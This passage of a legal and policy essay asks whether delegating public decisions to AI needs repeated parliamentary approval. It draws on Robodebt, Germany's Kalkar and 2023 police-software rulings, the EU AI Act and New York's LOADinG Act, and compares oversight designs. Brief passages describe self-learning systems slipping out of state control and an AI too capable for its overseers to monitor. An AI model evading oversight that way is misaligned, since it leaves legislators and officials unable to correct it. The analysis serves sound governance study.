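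Gradual automation does meet opposition, as Robodebt shows. Critics, a class action and finally a Royal Commission stopped and exposed the scheme. But the government took about three years after the first heavy criticism to give up averaging as the sole basis for debts, and this scheme was unusually easy to oppose because hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions each arrived as a letter demanding money, which makes people angry. If a housing benefit is slightly too low and hardly anyone at the agency still checks the figures, people may never complain.

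## When legislatures must already decide, and decide again, about a technology

A legislature that waits for complaints may learn little about an automated system, because people do not go to court over errors they have not noticed. German constitutional law gives parliament some duties that apply even if no one complains. Under the essential-matters doctrine (*Wesentlichkeitstheorie*), parliament itself must decide questions essential to fundamental rights or to the community. It may leave the rest to ministers and officials.

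### What parliament may leave to the executive

The responsibility for integration applies to powers that Germany transfers to the EU, while the essential-matters doctrine governs how parliament and the executive divide work at home. If the Bundestag lets a ministry regulate a subject and dislikes the result, it can take the subject back with an ordinary law, without the agreement of 26 other governments. This is probably why the domestic rule is looser. One sufficiently precise statute can cover thousands of later decisions, whereas parliament must approve each use of a passerelle clause separately.

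The Federal Constitutional Court explained the doctrine in a decision about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. According to the abridged translation of *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the legislature must make "all crucial decisions in fundamental normative areas", especially where the state regulates basic rights. Whether a question is crucial, and how much the statute itself must settle, depends on the subject and on how intensely the rules affect people.

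The judges rejected the idea that parliament must decide everything of political importance. The Basic Law, for example, lets the chancellor set general policy guidelines and the president dissolve the Bundestag in certain situations. Both officeholders have democratic legitimacy, even though voters directly elect only the deputies.

These criteria give a court some guidance, but they are hard to apply in advance. An official who wants to let software decide a few more cases cannot look up whether the change is essential.

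### The reactor at Kalkar

A fast breeder reactor produces plutonium, which can fuel other reactors but can also be used in weapons. In December 1972 the authorities issued the first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a prototype fast breeder. They relied on section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, which requires a licence for every nuclear installation. An operator can get one only if it takes every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology".

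The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued. He lost in the first court, but the higher administrative court in Münster thought that a technology with such serious consequences needed more specific rules from parliament. In August 1977 it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), an abstract of the Münster court's reasoning, reports that the court considered separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law violated. *Kalkar I* (1978), a Chinese translation of the Federal Constitutional Court's ruling, outlines the federal government's reply that the Münster court had extended the essential-matters doctrine too far.

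Meanwhile, the possibility of an adverse ruling pushed the government towards parliament. A government answer to deputies, Bundestag *Drucksache 8/1940*, mentions two cabinet decisions from late 1977. The cabinet was considering an amendment that would list the permitted reactor types and restrict breeders, because it wanted the legislature to end the legal uncertainty quickly.

On 8 August 1978 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld section 7. It agreed that only the legislature could decide whether to allow the peaceful use of nuclear energy, because of its far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom, equality and general living conditions. But the legislature had already made this decision by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which also covered fast breeders. The legislature did not have to declare separately that it accepted their risks.

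This was generous to parliament, because a deputy who voted for nuclear power in general had not necessarily thought about plutonium reactors. In 2009, however, the same Senate of the court held that a general approval of majority voting did not cover the loss of a veto in each individual field.

### How much uncertainty parliament may accept

The court also had to decide whether section 7 was too vague. It described three ways to write a technical safety standard. A statute can refer to generally recognised technical rules, which officials can check by asking what most practitioners think, but these rules lag behind new developments. A statute can instead refer to the state of the art, which is more up to date but harder to establish. Section 7 went further and referred to existing scientific knowledge.

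The judges approved the open wording because it provided "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". As scientists learn more about a danger, operators have to take more precautions, without parliament having to amend the Act each time. Fixed limits might have been clearer, but they could have become outdated and left people less safe.

Parliament could also accept a residual risk by allowing the authorities to license a reactor even if they cannot rule out future damage with absolute certainty. However, the probability of an accident must be as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower it must be. The court left the risk assessment to the executive, which can adjust safety measures faster than parliament can pass laws.

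### The duty to re-examine

The constitution may require the legislature to re-examine its first decision if new and unforeseen developments call the basis of that decision into question. The court added that all state organs must make every effort to recognise possible dangers in time. If the dangers feared in Münster became probable, the legislature would have to act again.

The judges saw no need for this in 1978, mainly because Kalkar was only a prototype. The legislature would not decide on large-scale use until the 1990s at the earliest, and the prototype was supposed to help prepare that decision. This reasoning works only if the legislature makes that second decision. Robodebt also began as a pilot, but it grew without a proper second decision.

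Under *Kalkar*, a change in the facts triggers re-examination, rather than a specified event as under the Responsibility for Integration Act. The court left it to the "responsible political organs" to judge whether the dangers had become probable, so a legislature that would rather not reopen a question has a large say in whether it must.

The duty is also hard to enforce. The farmer in the *Kalkar* case sued over a particular licence and needed a court willing to refer the statute. In 1985 the Federal Administrative Court relied on *Kalkar* to limit administrative courts' review of licences, according to a court letter quoted in a pleading about the Biblis nuclear plant, published by the doctors' organisation IPPNW. A constitutional complaint over parliament's inaction would probably succeed only if parliament had ignored fairly obvious evidence, since the judges said they had no legal criteria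 for weighing such risks.

The reactor returned to parliament anyway, for political reasons. On 14 December 1978, four months after the ruling, the agenda in the Bundestag's *125. Sitzung* (1978) included an opposition motion on Kalkar and a motion from the governing parties on a commission of inquiry. Marth's *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* reports that construction was completed in 1985. By then the governing party in North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the reactor never went into operation.

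Both sides of the nuclear power debate later cited the ruling. A text on the phase-out, reproduced by the online chronicle Energie-Chronik, refers to *Kalkar* in arguing that Germany should tolerate the risks only for a limited time. A legal opinion published by the Bavarian Environment Ministry cites it for the view that the legislature may choose for or against nuclear power, and concludes that the legislature could extend the plants' operating lives by an ordinary law. So parliament can reopen its decision in either direction, but it may need political pressure to do so.

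### Police software in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2023 the court applied stricter standards to software. In 2017 Hesse had bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by the American company Palantir, which it ran as hessenDATA. The Land parliament did not create a specific legal basis for it until 2018, when the police were already using such methods, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023). Hamburg's parliament largely copied the provision in 2019, but the Hamburg police had not used it by the time of the judgment.

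The platform linked separate police databases so officers could search for connections between people, places and events. About 2,100 people had access, and they used it in around 14,000 cases a year. The data covered witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in traffic accidents. At the hearing, Hesse's interior ministry argued that nobody in the data was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because the police had documented something about each of them.

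Eleven people filed complaints. On 16 February 2023 the court struck down the power to analyse data as a precaution against serious crime when no specific danger yet existed. In Hesse this power accounted for about 12,000 of the 14,000 cases. The judges declared the Hamburg provision void but let Hesse keep its version until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. For instance, the police had to suspect that someone had committed a particularly serious offence and expect similar ones that would endanger lives or the security of the state.

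Both laws also contained a separate power to analyse data to avert a danger. The court did not review this power because the complainants had not argued their case against it in enough detail, so it remained in force.

### What the law itself must contain

The court gave the legislature a choice. If it permits broad analysis, the police may use it only when there is at least an identifiable danger to particularly important interests, such as life or the security of the state. If it wants to let them act earlier, it must limit the data and the methods so narrowly that the intrusion becomes much less severe. In that case, the legislature itself must lay down the basic rules, including:

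- which datasets the police may include, and how far they may do so automatically;
- which officers may use the platform, and for what reasons;
- a ban on using data from the surveillance of homes or remote searches of computers;
- limits on the degree of automation and on how the software may match data;
- an explicit exclusion of self-learning systems.

Police authorities can fill in technical details, but they must document and publish them as general rules. The court required this because people usually do not know that the police have analysed their data, and so rarely sue. Administrative courts therefore have little opportunity to clarify vague provisions.

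Hesse's lawyers pointed out that the police already restricted access and checked each case before an analysis. The judges accepted that this might limit the intrusion in practice, but they wanted the restrictions written into law. An authority that voluntarily limits its software can just as easily remove the limit.

### Software that does not exist yet

According to the Federal Constitutional Court, self-learning systems can refine the profiles that officers use, or create new ones, and combine them in further steps. Their results can become so hard to trace back to human programming that the state loses control over them. The court allows police to use such systems, but requires special procedural safeguards. A law must exclude them completely only if it allows analysis before an identifiable danger exists and justifies this by restricting the methods of analysis.

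Hamburg's legislature had tried to rule them out by replacing "data analysis" with "data interpretation" in the final text, but the judges saw no real difference between the terms. *Artificial intelligence in court*, a comment published by the Bavarian research institute bidt, notes that Hesse used only an ordinary algorithm, but its law was worded so broadly that the police could also have used AI. The court therefore judged the law as if the police were using AI.

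The court measures the severity of a power by what the law permits, so it did not help the two Länder to argue that the technology was still limited or that the police had no plans to use all their powers. If the wording would also cover more capable software in ten years, the legislature has to justify the use of that software now.

This is compatible with *Kalkar*, where the court welcomed an open standard because it would adapt to scientific progress. The Atomic Energy Act placed stricter duties on the operator as science advanced, whereas the police laws would have given the state more power over citizens. A clause that lets an agency use "state-of-the-art automation" would resemble the police laws, since each improvement in the software would widen what the agency could do.

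### Legislation and litigation since 2023

On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced that he would seek a legal basis in the Police Tasks Act for VeRA, a new search and analysis system. According to Euro Security (2023), he also promised to brief the Bavarian parliament that March on a review of the system's source code and the effects of the ruling. In Hesse, by contrast, the police had started using their platform before a specific law existed.

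GFF, a German civil rights organisation that supported the 2023 complaints, has also challenged rules on police data analysis in Bavaria and Hesse. Both cases were still pending in June 2026. The court may therefore have to decide whether newer rules are narrow enough, and perhaps which safeguards self-learning systems require, a question it left open in 2023.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

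The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the legislature a weaker role in later changes. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, such as assessing whether people are entitled to public benefits. Providers must meet additional requirements for these systems, such as designing them so that people can oversee them.

The European Commission can change the list by delegated act, without a new law. According to *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*, a page by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission may add or modify a use if it belongs to an area already in the annex and its risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Under Article 7(3), the Commission can also remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk, provided the overall level of protection does not fall.

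The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure as amended in July 2026. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which then have three months to object. Either can extend this period by three months. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

Suppose the Commission decides in 2030 to remove benefits software from the list. The European Parliament can stop this only with the votes of a majority of all its members, currently 361 of 720. If Parliament is too busy with the budget to vote and the Council does not object, the requirement to design the software for human oversight lapses after three months. The German court ruled that silence cannot count as approval under passerelle clauses.

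The delegation itself also continues by default. The Commission received the power for five years from 1 August 2024 and must report on it nine months before the period ends. The power then renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal in time. Either institution can revoke the power at any point, but acts already in force remain valid.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments dated 8 July 2026, left Article 7 unchanged but gave the Commission further powers under Article 97. The Commission can now limit certain duties for AI in regulated products if other EU product rules offer equivalent protection. The same law postponed the duties for uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 7 is in the same chapter as those duties, so the Commission may have to wait until then to change the list.

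The legislature kept the decision about which uses to prohibit. In the same package, the European Union used the ordinary legislative procedure to amend Article 5 and ban AI systems for producing sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This division resembles the essential-matters doctrine. EU law reserves the essential elements of an act for the legislature, and the AI Act treats changes to the high-risk list as non-essential.

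The comparison with passerelle clauses makes the AI Act look somewhat worse than it is. Adding a use to the list increases protection, and requiring a full law for that would mostly help companies that want to avoid regulation. The power to remove a use is also much narrower than governments' freedom to give up a veto. But removing a use or limiting a duty takes away a safeguard, so the case for requiring the legislature to vote is stronger there.

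### The benefits agency under these rules

Under the 2023 judgment, even the first small expansion in the invented housing benefit case could require the legislature's approval. If the statute allowed software to decide only renewals in which nothing has changed, the agency could automate the first 150,000 cases but would need an amendment for the next batch, however small. A fixed limit prevents small steps from adding up, as they can under a 20% threshold that applies to each step separately.

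German constitutional law probably does not require such a precise limit for housing benefit. The court based its demands on how deeply covert police analysis intrudes on people who may never learn of it. A benefits decision is usually less intrusive, and the applicant receives a letter and can appeal. The court might therefore accept a broader clause, and a single vote could then cover all six years.

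These rules help least when human review weakens, because the statute still describes a process in which people decide. Under *Kalkar*, one could argue that parliament would have to reconsider the statute, because it authorised the software on the assumption that officials would check it. But someone must first discover that this assumption no longer holds. In 2023 the court suggested that the state might need to monitor how complex police software performs over time, but this would not necessarily show whether its users still paid attention.

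The 2023 judgment is more useful against supplier updates. If the law excludes self-learning systems, a ministry cannot lawfully introduce one through a maintenance contract. If the law leaves the type of system open, a court can assess everything the law permits, including versions nobody has built yet.

But a court will usually examine one provision at a time. If separate laws allow software to decide on housing benefit, student grants and residence permits, each may contain enough detail to satisfy the doctrine. Neither *Kalkar* nor the 2023 judgment requires parliament to consider these laws together and ask how many of the state's decisions officials still make.

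## Whether delegation to AI needs continuing legislative approval

A duty of continuing legislative approval would send an agency back to parliament as software takes over more of its work. The case for such a duty follows the German court's reasoning about EU powers fairly closely:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if voters can trace it to a legislature that answers to them.
2. A legislature that approves automation once cannot foresee what later systems will do under that approval.
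3. Steps too small to prompt a review add up to a large transfer.
4. The transfer is hard to reverse afterwards.
5. The legislature must therefore approve the transfer again as it grows.

### Who has argued for this

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) comes closest. O'Keefe wants the US Congress to name certain high-risk uses of AI and ban them by default. The president could then propose a particular system, describing its safeguards, its users and the changes the agency may later make to it. Congress would lift the ban for that system alone by passing an ordinary law. Officials who wilfully ignored the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

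His reasons cover the first two premises. Soldiers and civil servants can resist unlawful orders, and obedient software would remove that check. Congress cannot write rules in advance for every design choice, but it can judge a finished proposal, much as the Senate judges a nominee for office. He does not argue that small steps add up. He suggests requiring approval for AI in criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. He would leave many agencies out entirely, so a housing benefit agency could probably automate as it liked.

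Other recent work contains parts of the argument. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, count algorithmic welfare allocation among "acts of rule", which the governed must authorise. According to *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), AI has only the legitimacy it borrows from people and institutions, so they have to keep justifying its authority. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) calls for monitoring that catches "what no single decision reveals", which is close to the third premise.

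*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) already proposes a form of recurring approval, with certificates that regulators could revoke when a system changes beyond its approved scope. The argument for continuing legislative approval is unusual because parliament, rather than a regulator, would decide.

### Whether any power changes hands

One can reject the argument by denying that automation transfers power. On this view, an official who uses a calculator or software to apply a rule is still the one applying it. British law treats benefits decisions this way. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* allows the minister's decisions to be made by an official or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible".

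Whether this description is accurate depends on what the responsible officer does. Under American law, the government may not give private parties governmental authority without supervision (Congressional Research Service, *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, 2026). The doctrine deals with people and companies, but supervision seems a sensible dividing line for software too. As long as an official reads each recommendation and can refuse it, the housing benefit software is a tool. By the sixth year nobody reads 900,000 of the decisions, and the officer's responsibility mostly determines who takes the blame.

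The minister still answers to parliament for those decisions and, unlike a minister who has given up a veto in Brussels, can correct a mistake by ordering the agency to stop. The objection is therefore harder to answer here than in the EU cases.

But deputies can only question a minister about what they know about. In March 2025 a British minister told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, and that they had handled 44.46 million claims over an unspecified period. The barristers' magazine Counsel, which reports these figures, adds that a campaign group's public register lists nine automated tools for welfare administration, and that hardly any public information exists about six of them. Some of the 58 automations may be trivial, but deputies have no way to tell which.

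On its own, this premise supports only a duty to report. If ministers told parliament what their software did, deputies could hold them to account in the usual way. The case for requiring parliament's approval depends on the later premises.

Private firms that carry out public tasks are a bigger gap. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) describes how private insurers use algorithms to approve and deny coverage under Medicare, the American public health programme mainly for older people. Legislation can extend a duty to such firms. The New York State Assembly's bill, the *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2024), covered "any entity acting on behalf of" a state agency, so an agency could not have avoided it by hiring a contractor.

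A clause requiring parliament to approve further delegation by the state would not cover a bank that lets software decide on mortgages, or Anthropic's use of Claude to build its next model. Parliament can regulate these firms, but approving each step they take would make little sense, because they are not exercising parliament's authority. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people will lose influence through the economy and culture as well as the state, a duty on state organs would leave much of that loss unaddressed.

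### What a single approval can cover

A defender of the British rule could say that parliament has already foreseen everything important, because it decided who gets which benefit and a better computer does not change that decision.

This argument is convincing for arithmetic. A deputy who has fixed the income limit for a benefit does not need to know which machine compares a claimant's income with it. The amendment to administrative procedure in the papers of the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a German state parliament, stays close to such cases by allowing fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion.

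But an official without discretion may still have to find out whether two people live together as a couple, and a new model could give a quite different result from the old one. Section 2 of the British Act covers both models. Parliament has amended the section several times, adding seven entries between 2002 and 2016 to the list of laws under which a computer may decide. Each amendment extended the list of benefits without specifying the type of computer. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 is similarly broad, at least in its heading, which Services Australia gives as "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions".

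Newer laws could repeat this on a larger scale. The *Hessisches KI-Verwaltungsgesetz*, a bill in the Hessischer Landtag (Hesse's state parliament), would create one statutory basis for AI throughout the public administration. Guckelberger (2024) argues in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* that the essential-matters doctrine determines whether automated decisions need further legislation. Such a general law may therefore not be enough for every use.

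*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) criticizes documents governing AI for not stating the conditions under which they cease to apply, a default it calls "implicit permanent validity". It recommends following the aviation standard DO-330, which requires a software tool to be checked again after any change that affects how its outputs relate to the aims of certification. The applicant must show that a change has no such effect. In *Kalkar*, the Federal Constitutional Court also treated new facts as a reason to re-examine a law, but it did not specify in advance which facts would count.

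A benefits agency could apply the aviation rule to updates of its AI system. Before installing a new version, it would run last year's files through both versions and compare the results. If the results were almost the same, the existing approval would still stand.

### Whether harmless steps can add up to harm

Schneier and Sanders describe a government "incrementally transformed by AI", largely without people's notice or consent. But a large number of small steps is not in itself a problem. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the officials did, an agency that automates 90% of its decisions has improved most of its service.

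This would be right if each step were independent, but the early steps are safe partly because officials still read most of the files. In the housing benefit case, a fault that affects one decision in 50,000 causes 20 errors a year. If officials review every file and catch half the errors, they find ten similar mistakes and will probably look for a common cause. If they review only 100,000 files, they can expect to find one, which they will correct without looking for a cause.

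In practice it could be worse, because the agency would sensibly keep the hardest cases for its officials, who would then never see a fault in simple renewals. The later steps remove people who would have noticed faults in the earlier ones, and an assessment of the sixth step alone will not show this.

The agency can avoid some of the loss by having officials check a random sample of the automated decisions. This is a good reply to the third premise, and it is cheaper than a parliamentary vote. But it works only as long as the agency keeps funding the checks and the officials do them properly.

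### Whether the agency can switch the software off

Governments have withdrawn automated systems quickly. *The Digital Gorilla* describes a government that used an algorithm to set pupils' grades, dropped it after a public outcry and went back to assessments by teachers, who were still there and still knew their pupils.

Other public bodies will have fewer staff to return the work to. According to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* (2026), the General Services Administration, which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, announced plans to automate 1 million work hours a year after cutting nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024.

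If one official can review 6,000 files a year, the housing benefit agency needs about 167 reviewers at the start and 17 after the sixth step. To restore full review, it would have to hire 150 people and have the remaining 17 train them while also doing their own work. This would be expensive and slow, but clearly possible.

The law can also make a delegated power hard to take back. *Delegation Running Ratchet* (Diedrich 2026) discusses a point that two US Supreme Court justices raised in November 2025 during a case about tariffs. Congress can give the president a power by simple majority, but it will usually need a supermajority to take it back, because the president can veto the repeal. The paper is about presidents, not AI, and the German chancellor has no such veto. But a German government normally leads the majority in the Bundestag, and it is unlikely to ask that majority to take away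 software the government relies on.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that parliaments can delegate to central banks and regulators because they can monitor these bodies, judge their performance and revoke the delegation. But a system far more capable than its overseers might understand them better than they understand it, so they could no longer monitor it properly. That is a fair concern about very advanced AI, though housing benefit software does not need to be nearly that capable.

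The fourth premise is therefore weaker here than in the EU cases. Automation is hard to undo mostly because agencies lose trained staff. A law could address this, for example by requiring the agency to keep enough reviewers to take back a third of the cases.

### Whether a legislature is up to it

Even if all four premises hold, parliament may be the wrong body to give approval. O'Keefe says that perhaps the most compelling objection to his proposal is that Congress is gridlocked and would have to judge complex technical matters. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs? (2025)* describes the same difficulty in existing administrative law, where other branches of government struggle to oversee specialised agencies.

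O'Keefe proposes a new congressional office with its own AI experts, some working for the majority and some for the minority, so that each side has advice it trusts. He admits that this is unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber". Bull (2025), in *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions*, is more optimistic and argues that Congress could give agencies much more detailed directions than it does. But his report comes from the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, and Congress might be able to write more detailed laws without being able to assess an AI model.

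AI might also help legislators. Schneier and Sanders mention a model that the French government built to help parliament handle amendments, and report that a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States were using AI by the end of 2024. But if deputies rely on AI to assess the agencies' software, they will need a way to check its advice too.

Expertise would not stop deputies from approving things by routine. The German record on EU matters is discouraging, since none of the steps known to have gone through section 7 was refused. The best argument for a vote is that it still makes the agency produce figures and gives opponents a chance to dispute them. A report could do much of this without a vote, but a minister can ignore criticism of a report and cannot continue a project without a required approval.

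Approval also takes time. Germany needed months for its 2022 law on sanctions offences, and claimants waiting for money would not welcome a similar delay. Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* cites an estimate that saving one minute on each of about 143 million British government transactions a year would free the equivalent of 1,200 person-years of work. Delaying approval would postpone such savings, though they are probably harder to achieve in practice than on paper.

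O'Keefe would let Congress approve certain later changes in advance, such as security fixes and better user interfaces. For a sudden backlog, a law could allow automation that ends automatically. Diedrich cites an American trade law that lets the president impose an import surcharge for no more than 150 days unless Congress extends it. Without automatic expiry, an emergency exception would continue until parliament ended it, and would soon become the normal route.

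These replies do not justify a vote on every piece of software. The argument is strongest for decisions about individuals, where errors are hard to see and the agency is losing the staff who could correct them. Even there, how much parliament could achieve depends heavily on which event requires the agency to seek its approval again.

### Approving listed steps

The Responsibility for Integration Act uses a list, and the New York Assembly bill would have applied a similar idea to benefits. It would have barred state agencies from using automated decision-making systems to deliver public assistance unless the use was "specifically authorized in law". The definition included software that only supports a human decision, so the housing benefit agency would have needed a law before its first automated recommendation.

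The bill did not define how specific a law had to be. If parliament authorises "software for housing benefit", one vote covers all six steps and every update. If parliament instead authorises particular kinds of cases, such as unchanged renewals or first claims by employees, the agency needs six laws in six years. Deputies would then know exactly what they were approving, but they might well compare each batch only with the one before.

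A financial threshold would keep small matters off the list. Ballotpedia's *Reform proposals related to the nondelegation doctrine* describes an American proposal, the REINS Act, that would require Congress to approve agency rules with a yearly impact of at least $100 million. But an agency could issue three rules of $40 million each without approval, just as the housing benefit agency stays below 20% at every step.

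The main drawback of continuing approval is the parliamentary time it would take. US federal agencies disclosed roughly 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before, according to the Manhattan Institute. To keep up with the roughly 1,500 additional uses, a legislature that sits 100 days a year would have to approve 15 a day or combine them in large bills that few members would read. Most of these uses probably don't involve decisions about people, so a sensible list of uses that need approval would be much shorter.

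A list of steps that need legislative approval does not cover a gradual weakening of review by officials. Officials could go from catching half the errors to catching a quarter without anyone taking a listed step.

### A ceiling measured from a fixed baseline

Under a cumulative ceiling, parliament would limit the total delegated rather than the size of each step. For example, the law might allow at most 20% of housing benefit decisions to be removed from individual review, counting from the year before the first step. The agency could then take a first step that removes 15% without asking parliament, but it would need approval for a second step that brings the total to 30%.

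If parliament raises the ceiling by 20 percentage points each time, the agency has to return for approval before the second, third, fifth and sixth steps. The fourth step needs no vote because it brings the total to exactly 60%, which is the ceiling at that point. Deputies therefore vote four times, and each bill includes how far the agency has moved from the starting point. At the last vote, they know they are deciding whether to go from 75% to 90%.

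At each approval, Parliament should change the permitted total but must keep the same starting year as the baseline. If the count restarts at zero each time, the agency again faces only a threshold for single steps.

A ceiling needs a countable unit, and decisions are less uniform than euros. An unchanged renewal counts as much as a refusal that makes a family lose its flat. The agency could also have officials approve files in batches of 50 and still record each one as reviewed. A ceiling on decisions without review might even encourage this, because decisions that officials reviewed poorly would not count towards it.

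#### Counting the errors that officials catch

The law could instead limit how far the number of detected errors may fall. An audit office would plant files with known mistakes among the real ones and count how many of those mistakes the officials correct. If officials review every file and catch half the errors, they catch 50 of every 100 errors the software makes. With a 20% ceiling on the loss, that number may not fall below 40 without a new law.

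The first step reduces it to 42.5, because officials now see only 85% of the files. The second would reduce it to 35 and so requires approval, as before. But if the officials start catching only a quarter of the errors, the number falls to 25 even if the agency has moved no cases. The agency would then have to go to parliament, which could accept the loss or pay for more reviewers.

An audit office would need only 400 planted files a year to estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about five percentage points. The estimate would be less reliable than this margin suggests, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones and officials may learn to recognise them. The test also assumes that errors are spread evenly across cases. Still, this ceiling is the only design considered here that requires a vote when review gets worse.

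### Authorisations that expire

An authorisation with an end date expires even if no one has noticed a change. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests a sunset clause for public-sector systems that make decisions about people, with an evaluation after, say, three years. If the results were disappointing, the authority should consider abolishing the system.

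That rule is milder than automatic expiry. Diedrich thinks a time limit solves the problem of taking power back only if the power ends automatically. If Congress has to pass a measure to end it, as with American national emergencies, the president can veto that measure. The Commission's power to amend the AI Act's high-risk list has a similar weakness, since it renews automatically unless someone objects.

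Under a three-year authorisation, parliament would vote before the agency's first step, again after three years, when officials would have stopped reviewing 45% of decisions, and again after six, when they would have stopped reviewing 90%. Between votes, the agency could proceed as it chose without further approval. If parliament refused the first renewal, officials would have to review another 450,000 files a year, which would take 75 people who no longer work there, so parliament would almost certainly renew.

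The threat of expiry is credible only if the agency can work without the software for a while. The law could phase out an authorisation over a year, giving the agency time to hire, or require the agency to keep reviewers in reserve. Keeping reviewers in reserve would use up part of the savings that justified the automation, and ministries would presumably resist it.

If officials become careless and no cases move, the matter still comes before parliament at the end of the third year. But without tests like those described above, deputies would see no sign that officials had become less careful and would probably renew the authorisation without much discussion.

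### Reports and a minority's right to sue

New York has tried something close to the fourth design. The version that passed in June 2024, the New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2023), omitted the Assembly's requirement of specific authorisation and allowed automated systems in benefits only with "continued and operational meaningful human review". Agencies had to assess each system at least every two years and before any material change that might affect its results, and send the assessment to the governor and the leaders of both houses at least 30 days before putting the system into use.

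For the housing benefit agency, this means a report before each of the six steps and no votes. If a quarter of the deputies could also take the agency to court, as they can force a subsidiarity action in Germany, they would have a strong case in the first year, because the law requires human review and the agency has just abolished it for 150,000 decisions.

The agency's obvious response to a strict rule against removing review is to keep the review and make it quicker. Under the New York definition, reviewers must understand the system, have training and have the authority to change its decisions, but the definition sets no minimum time per file or rate of disagreement. An official who approves 50 files at a time might satisfy it, so the strict rule could lead to weaker review. A court could look at how the agency works in practice, but only if the deputies had evidence to bring.

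The Bundestag's minority has never used its right to bring a subsidiarity action, so a right to sue may have little effect by itself. Courts can also enforce only legal requirements, so if the statute simply allows software to decide on housing benefit, the minority has no grounds to sue.

New York's requirements for human review and assessments were never tested, because they were repealed before they applied to any agency. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December 2024, and most of it was due to take effect a year later. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports that an amendment of February 2025 removed both requirements and added an inventory of AI systems. According to the Manhattan Institute, the legislature restored them in an expansion that Hochul signed in December 2025, then repealed them again in February 2026.

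The part of the law that survived protects employees. Most public employers in New York may not transfer their employees' existing duties to an AI system, at least until the rule expires in July 2028. The Manhattan Institute, which opposes the law, thinks this blocks almost any useful automation in government. The rule would probably have stopped the housing benefit agency at its first step, though to protect staff rather than claimants. It might not have stopped a simple calculation like Robodebt's, because the definition of AI excludes basic rule-based systems.

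Unions wanted the employment rules and helped draft their later extensions. No comparable group seems to have fought as hard for the assessments. A duty may be difficult to keep in law if it benefits claimants in general, most of whom will never know that an official missed an error.

### The four designs compared

The table assumes that a general law has already created each scheme, and counts only the later votes on the housing benefit agency.

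| Design | First vote | Votes in six years | If review weakens but no cases move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed steps, one for each kind of case | Before step 1 | 6 | No vote |
| Ceiling of 20% on decisions without review | Before step 2 | 4 | No vote |
| Ceiling of 20% on the loss of detected errors | Before step 2 | 4 | Vote once tests show the loss |
| Expiry after three years | Before step 1 | 3 | Vote at the end of year 3, perhaps without the relevant facts |
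| Reports and a minority's right to sue | None | 0 | Possible lawsuit, if a report reveals it |

A country with 100 such agencies would need about 100 votes a year under the list, 67 under either ceiling and 50 under expiry. That is a lot for any parliament. It could let a committee approve smaller increases, as the Bundestag's budget committee did for some euro rescue guarantees, and require a full law only when, for instance, an agency would first delegate more than half of its decisions to AI.

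The ceiling on detected errors also works well with an expiry date. If every approval lapses after three years unless parliament has voted again in the meantime, the growing agency reaches the ceiling and has to return to parliament before any approval expires, so the expiry date adds no votes during the six years. The date matters only once the agency stops expanding, when it protects against a decline that the tests have missed.

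This combination would still treat each agency separately, so several could each stay just below 20% and never come before parliament. A yearly statement alongside the budget could list every agency's share of decisions made without review and its test results, and would require only one debate. The statement could not combine these figures into one meaningful total, because receiving a slightly smaller student grant is not the same harm as having to leave the country.
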